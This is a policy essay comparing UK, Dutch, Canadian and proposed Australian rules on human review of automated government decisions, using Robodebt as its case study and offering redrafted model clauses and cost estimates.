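Changing one word in the law, from "must" to "may", made Australia's automatic welfare cancellations unlawful. The wording of a duty of human review matters in the same way. Its drafters have to decide which decisions it covers, when a person looks at them, what that person may see and change, who must prove the facts, and what happens if the review was only a formality.

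These choices differ across four existing texts. In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the inherited version of Article 22 and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance on meaningful human intervention advises organisations on designing reviews that satisfy the GDPR. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, is a policy that binds federal departments. In Australia, Kate Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, is still a proposal.

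### Which decisions the duty covers

A duty limited to AI, like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, is the cheapest because it covers the fewest systems, but it would not have covered Robodebt. The UK Act covers any technology that processes personal data. Its safeguards apply to a "significant" decision if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

An agency can therefore still avoid the safeguards by giving an official a meaningful part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that in UK law human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and may also be required by data protection law. An agency with a weak review process thus has a reason to describe it as meaningful.

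*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind Chaney's bill, proposes a wider trigger. It would cover any decision that an automated process makes or "materially influences", whether the process uses AI or fixed rules, so adding an official would not take a decision outside the framework. But it would also cover calculating a rebate after a doctor's visit, which has little need for human review.

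Canada deals with this by sorting systems into four levels according to their likely impact, and asks more of departments at the higher levels. Chaney's bill also has stricter rules for high-risk uses. But an agency that rates its own system has a reason to rate it low.

The word "decision" can also make the duty too narrow. In Australian administrative law, it usually means something final, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). "Administrative action" is broader and includes using a power to investigate someone. If the duty covered only decisions, an agency could argue, as the Dutch State did over SyRI, that selecting people for investigation is not a decision.

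According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney's bill applies to "significant automated administrative action", so it might cover a fraud model that only selects files. The Attorney-General's Department warns that the broader term could also burden agencies with duties over actions that don't directly affect anyone's rights.

### Before the decision or on request

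Under the UK Act, an organisation that makes a significant decision by computer must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The person has to ask for the intervention. Few people do, which keeps costs down but is also the main weakness of this approach.

The Act has a different rule for law enforcement. The police may withhold these safeguards if, for example, providing them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who is never told about an automated decision therefore gets a human review automatically, while a benefit claimant has to request one. The police rule makes sense because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about, but Robodebt recipients whose letters went to an old address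 were in the same position.

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. The Australian consultation paper suggests a compromise for sensitive decisions, in which the computer may grant a claim but must refer a possible refusal to an official. Officials would then review adverse decisions, the kind that caused the harm in Robodebt and the childcare benefits affair.

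The Attorney-General's Department objects that where the law leaves no discretion, a referral may add cost and delay without changing the outcome. The objection holds if the facts are right. In the hypothetical case of the payslip for €9,400, the official would have no discretion over the income limit but could still discover that the woman had earned €940.

Such a rule must also define an unfavourable decision. Australia's aged care algorithm may grant a woman some care but less than her assessor thinks she needs. If the rule counted every grant as favourable, nobody would have to review her case.

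Chaney's policy paper says a person should have to check high-risk decisions and be allowed to override them. OPAX's summary of the bill lists only a "human override capability". If the enacted text required only that, an official could cancel a wrong debt after the recipient called, but nobody would have to check the debts of people who never called.

### What the reviewer must see and may change

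The UK Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement. Anyone deciding whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, but the Act does not mention the reviewer's evidence, time or authority. With Parliament's approval, the government can make regulations stating that human involvement in a particular kind of case is or is not meaningful. These regulations could either accept or rule out confirmations that take 96 seconds.

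The data protection regulator has consulted on draft guidance, and regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require it to write a code of practice. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) expected the code later that year.

The Act has a separate test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who can reject a decision has that opportunity even if she never opens a file. The word "meaningful" in the ordinary test makes the result depend on what she actually contributed.

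The Dutch guidance is much more specific about the reviewer's evidence, workload and freedom to disagree, though it sets no minimum time per case. A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce, but agencies might treat it as a target, and reviewers would waste time on simple checks. Under the flexible approach, however, an agency can argue over whether it met each condition, and guidance does not bind a court.

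The power to change a result can also be broad or narrow. The Australian consultation paper describes three versions, and the recent aged care proposals roughly correspond to them.

| When an official may replace the computer's decision | Recent example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it is incorrect | The government's plan for "clearly incorrect" aged care results | Leaves poor results that are not plainly wrong |
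| When it is not the "correct or preferable" one | Guidance for Australian bill drafters in 2025 | Different officials may prefer different results |
| Only when the new result is more favourable | The Senate's aged care bill | Errors in the person's favour remain |

The third example follows Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026), which reports that assessors could overturn a result if the tool had underestimated someone's needs. Ageing Australia, an industry body, told the outlet it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results.

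The Attorney-General's Department found that most existing Australian laws on automation allow an official to replace a decision but do not require it, even when the official finds an error. It suggests requiring the official at least to consider doing so. Most of these laws also do not state when a replacement takes effect. If a corrected benefit starts only on the day of the correction, the person may never receive the payments they missed before then.

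### Who must prove the facts

The UK Act contains no rule about the burden of proof. DHS could have met the Act's four safeguards by telling Robodebt recipients about the calculation, inviting their comments, assigning an official to anyone who asked and allowing objections. The official could still have upheld a debt because the recipient had no payslips.

One option in the Australian consultation paper would have done more, by requiring the person in charge of a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on information "on which an officer could have made that decision". This would have ruled out inferring what someone earned in a particular fortnight from a yearly total alone, because an officer could not lawfully do so.

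A stricter rule would require the agency to prove every disputed fact and bar it from treating silence as proof. Some people would then keep money they were not entitled to, a result Michigan accepted when it re-examined its averaged cases. An agency can reduce these losses if it has the power to demand pay records from employers, as Australian officials did before Robodebt.

### Whether a computer may exercise discretion

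The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australian government bills, gives examples of decisions that require judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. OPC tells departments to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a law to automate such decisions. Chaney's bill would generally forbid automating them.

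This would have applied directly to Australia's automatic welfare cancellations after April 2022, but would have done little about Robodebt, where the computer only did arithmetic.

A government can also avoid the ban by replacing the judgement with a formula. An aged care assessor uses judgement to decide how much help a woman needs, but once the rules convert the woman's answers into a funding level, the computer has no discretion to exercise. So a drafter who wants to protect clinical judgement must also provide for exceptions to the formula.

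The Australian government has moved in the opposite direction in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. A 2026 bill extended automation to "evaluative determinations", including those that involve discretion, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions would also be harder to review. UTS, the university where he co-directs an institute, argued that the bill should have covered only simple decisions without discretion (UTS, 2026). The responsible minister has since announced that the Senate passed the bill (Butler, 2026, *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*).

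Naming an official tells people whom to hold responsible for an automated decision, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed their case. Under OPC's guidance, a law that authorises automated decisions must name a person with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. The secretary of a department might therefore be treated as making 100,000 decisions a year without seeing any of them.

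### What follows from a nominal review

If officials must record the evidence they considered and their reasons, others can check the review later. Keeping this record takes time, and it can discourage officials from disagreeing with the system if they have to explain only overrides, as in Poland. Requiring reasons for every unfavourable decision would avoid that imbalance.

The four texts attach very different consequences to a review that was only a formality.

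| Text | When a person must be involved | If the involvement was nominal |
|---|---|---|
| UK Act | Afterwards, if the person asks | The decision counts as solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| Dutch guidance | Before the decision, if it is not to count as solely automated | Article 22 may prohibit the decision |
| Canadian directive | Before the decision, at the two highest impact levels | The department has broken a government policy |
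| Chaney's bill | An official must be able to override high-risk automation | The Ombudsman can review and audit the system |

The UK has put the word "meaningful" into its law on human review, but an agency whose review falls short of that standard faces weaker consequences than it would under the GDPR. The law forbids the resulting decision only if it uses specially protected data, such as health data, or relies on one particular legal ground for processing data. Otherwise, the agency only has to provide safeguards that it could have offered from the start.

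Making the decision invalid would give agencies a much stronger reason to carry out real reviews. But it could cancel thousands of correct decisions because of one fault in the procedure. If the rule applied to benefits the agency had granted, it could hurt the people it was meant to protect. A more workable rule would invalidate only unfavourable decisions and let the agency decide them again properly.

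### One clause, revised twice

A first draft of a duty for a benefits agency might read:

> An official must review every decision made by an automated system before it takes effect.

An agency could comply with the clause by having an official confirm 300 debts a day. She would not need to see any evidence or be able to change the result, and her signature would count as proof of review. The agency could also claim that the clause does not apply because its computer only recommends debts.

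The first revision deals with the signature and the trigger:

> Before an agency reduces, stops or reclaims a benefit on the basis of a computer's output, an official with authority to reach a different result must examine the evidence and record reasons.

This clause covers recommendations and would have given Robodebt staff the authority they lacked. But an official could still open the file of the man with the false debt of A$5,850, find only his yearly tax record, and write, "No reply received. Income averaged." She would have met the clause's requirements by examining the evidence in the file and recording a reason. The clause also sets no penalty for copying that note into every file.

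The second revision adds rules on proof, evidence and consequences:

> 1. An agency may reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit on the basis of a computer's output only after an official has decided the case under this section.
> 2. The official must have the evidence and reasons behind the output, enough time to consider them, and the power to reach any result the law allows.
> 3. The agency must prove the facts that justify the decision. Failure to reply is not proof.
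> 4. Before deciding, the official must try to speak to the person and must request any missing record the agency has the power to obtain.
> 5. The official must record what she considered and why she reached the result. The agency must keep that record until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.
> 6. If the agency cannot show that it complied, the decision has no effect, and the agency must return any money it took. It may then decide the case again.

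Under this version, the man's debt would fail because his yearly pay does not prove when he earned it. An official who asked the employer would learn that the job had ended in December. If the agency had ordered staff to confirm debts without asking, every such debt would be open to challenge, and the agency would have to defend its own records.

The Dutch mother would benefit less. The official would have to call her, but could reclaim €48 instead of €12,000 only if the law allowed it. Before October 2019, the Council of State held that it did not. A duty of human review cannot make a harsh benefits law proportionate. The clause also applies too late to help someone whom a biased model selects for an investigation that finds nothing. The agency would need a separate duty to compare the people it selects with a random sample.

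"Enough time" is still vague, and a court might have to decide what it means. But the agency would have to show that its officials had enough time, which it could do more easily than a claimant could show that they didn't.

### Cost, delay and consistency

Reviews like these would be expensive. If an official spent three hours on each of the 794,000 faulty debts that Carney counts in Robodebt, at A$100 an hour, the reviews would cost about A$238 million.

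- Work: 794,000 × 3 = 2,382,000 hours
- Cost: 2,382,000 × A$100 = about A$238 million
- Time for 500 officials who each work 1,600 hours a year: about three years

The cost is well below the A$660.5 million the government agreed to pay in the two class action settlements, though the assumptions are rough and the reviews would also have eliminated most of the expected savings. The three-year delay is a drawback, but in debt collection it mainly affects the agency, which has to wait for its money.

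Delay is much more harmful when people are waiting for a benefit. This is the best argument for letting computers approve straightforward claims. If an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would occupy about 31 officials. If the computer approves 90,000, about three officials could review the other 10,000.

Chaney's paper reports that people may wait up to 90 days for a review of an automated aged care or NDIS decision. Even the independent tribunal could only send an NDIS case back for another assessment with the same tool. A deadline would help with the wait, but these people also need a reviewer who can change the result.

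Officials reviewing Australian welfare penalties overturned about 4,900 reported failures after speaking to the people concerned, which gives some idea of what review can achieve. The published figures do not include the cost of those investigations, so the cost of each correction is unknown.

Evidence also supports the concern about consistency, since the Dutch officials who chose students for checks made a biased selection worse. The Attorney-General's Department expects a well-designed system to treat similar cases alike and reduce human bias. It also cites an earlier recommendation that officials discuss an override with a senior colleague first. That could catch eccentric decisions, but if only overrides need a discussion, busy officials will override less often. An agency can make decisions more consistent by publishing guidance on common exceptions and comparing how often different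 officials grant them to similar people.

### Australia's response to Robodebt

In July 2023, the royal commission recommended that the government "should consider" two measures on automation across government. The first was legislation for a consistent legal framework, with clear routes to review and openness about how the systems work (Recommendation 17.1). The second was creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2).

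The government accepted both recommendations in 2023, but this committed it to very little, since it had agreed only to consider the proposals. The Attorney-General's Department also described the commitments as commitments to consider in its 2024 paper. The department had found 46 laws that authorised automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none.

The Australian Attorney-General's Department consulted on automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports 41 written submissions and 20 survey responses. Of the 20 people surveyed, 17 thought it very important that a human could fix an automated error. The survey is far too small to represent the public, but some people who made submissions or attended meetings also called for human intervention at several stages.

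By November 2025, OPC had told departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) that the Attorney-General's Department was developing legislation with standard provisions. OPC also expected any new law on automated decisions to let an official substitute a better decision. The version of 5 March 2026 omits both passages. It still expects transparency and safeguards, but refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements. The government may have kept the override requirement without publishing it there, but people outside government now have less published guidance to hold it to.

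In July 2026, ministers announced in *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement contains no draft law or timetable. Kate Chaney MP complained in *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'* (2026) that the government had done nothing to make another Robodebt less likely.

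She introduced her own bill that September. Besides the rules on override and discretion, it would require agencies to assess risks beforehand, notify the people affected and explain decisions to them. It would also create a public register of automated systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them, which would largely carry out recommendation 17.2. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), at least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making, but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites.

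OPAX records no vote on the bill since its second reading began on 7 September, and a bill from an independent member is unlikely to pass the House without the government's support. The government has not introduced a framework of its own. The disclosure rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making preparing for the new transparency obligation* warns that the rule may cover even a spreadsheet, but it does not require an official to review the results.
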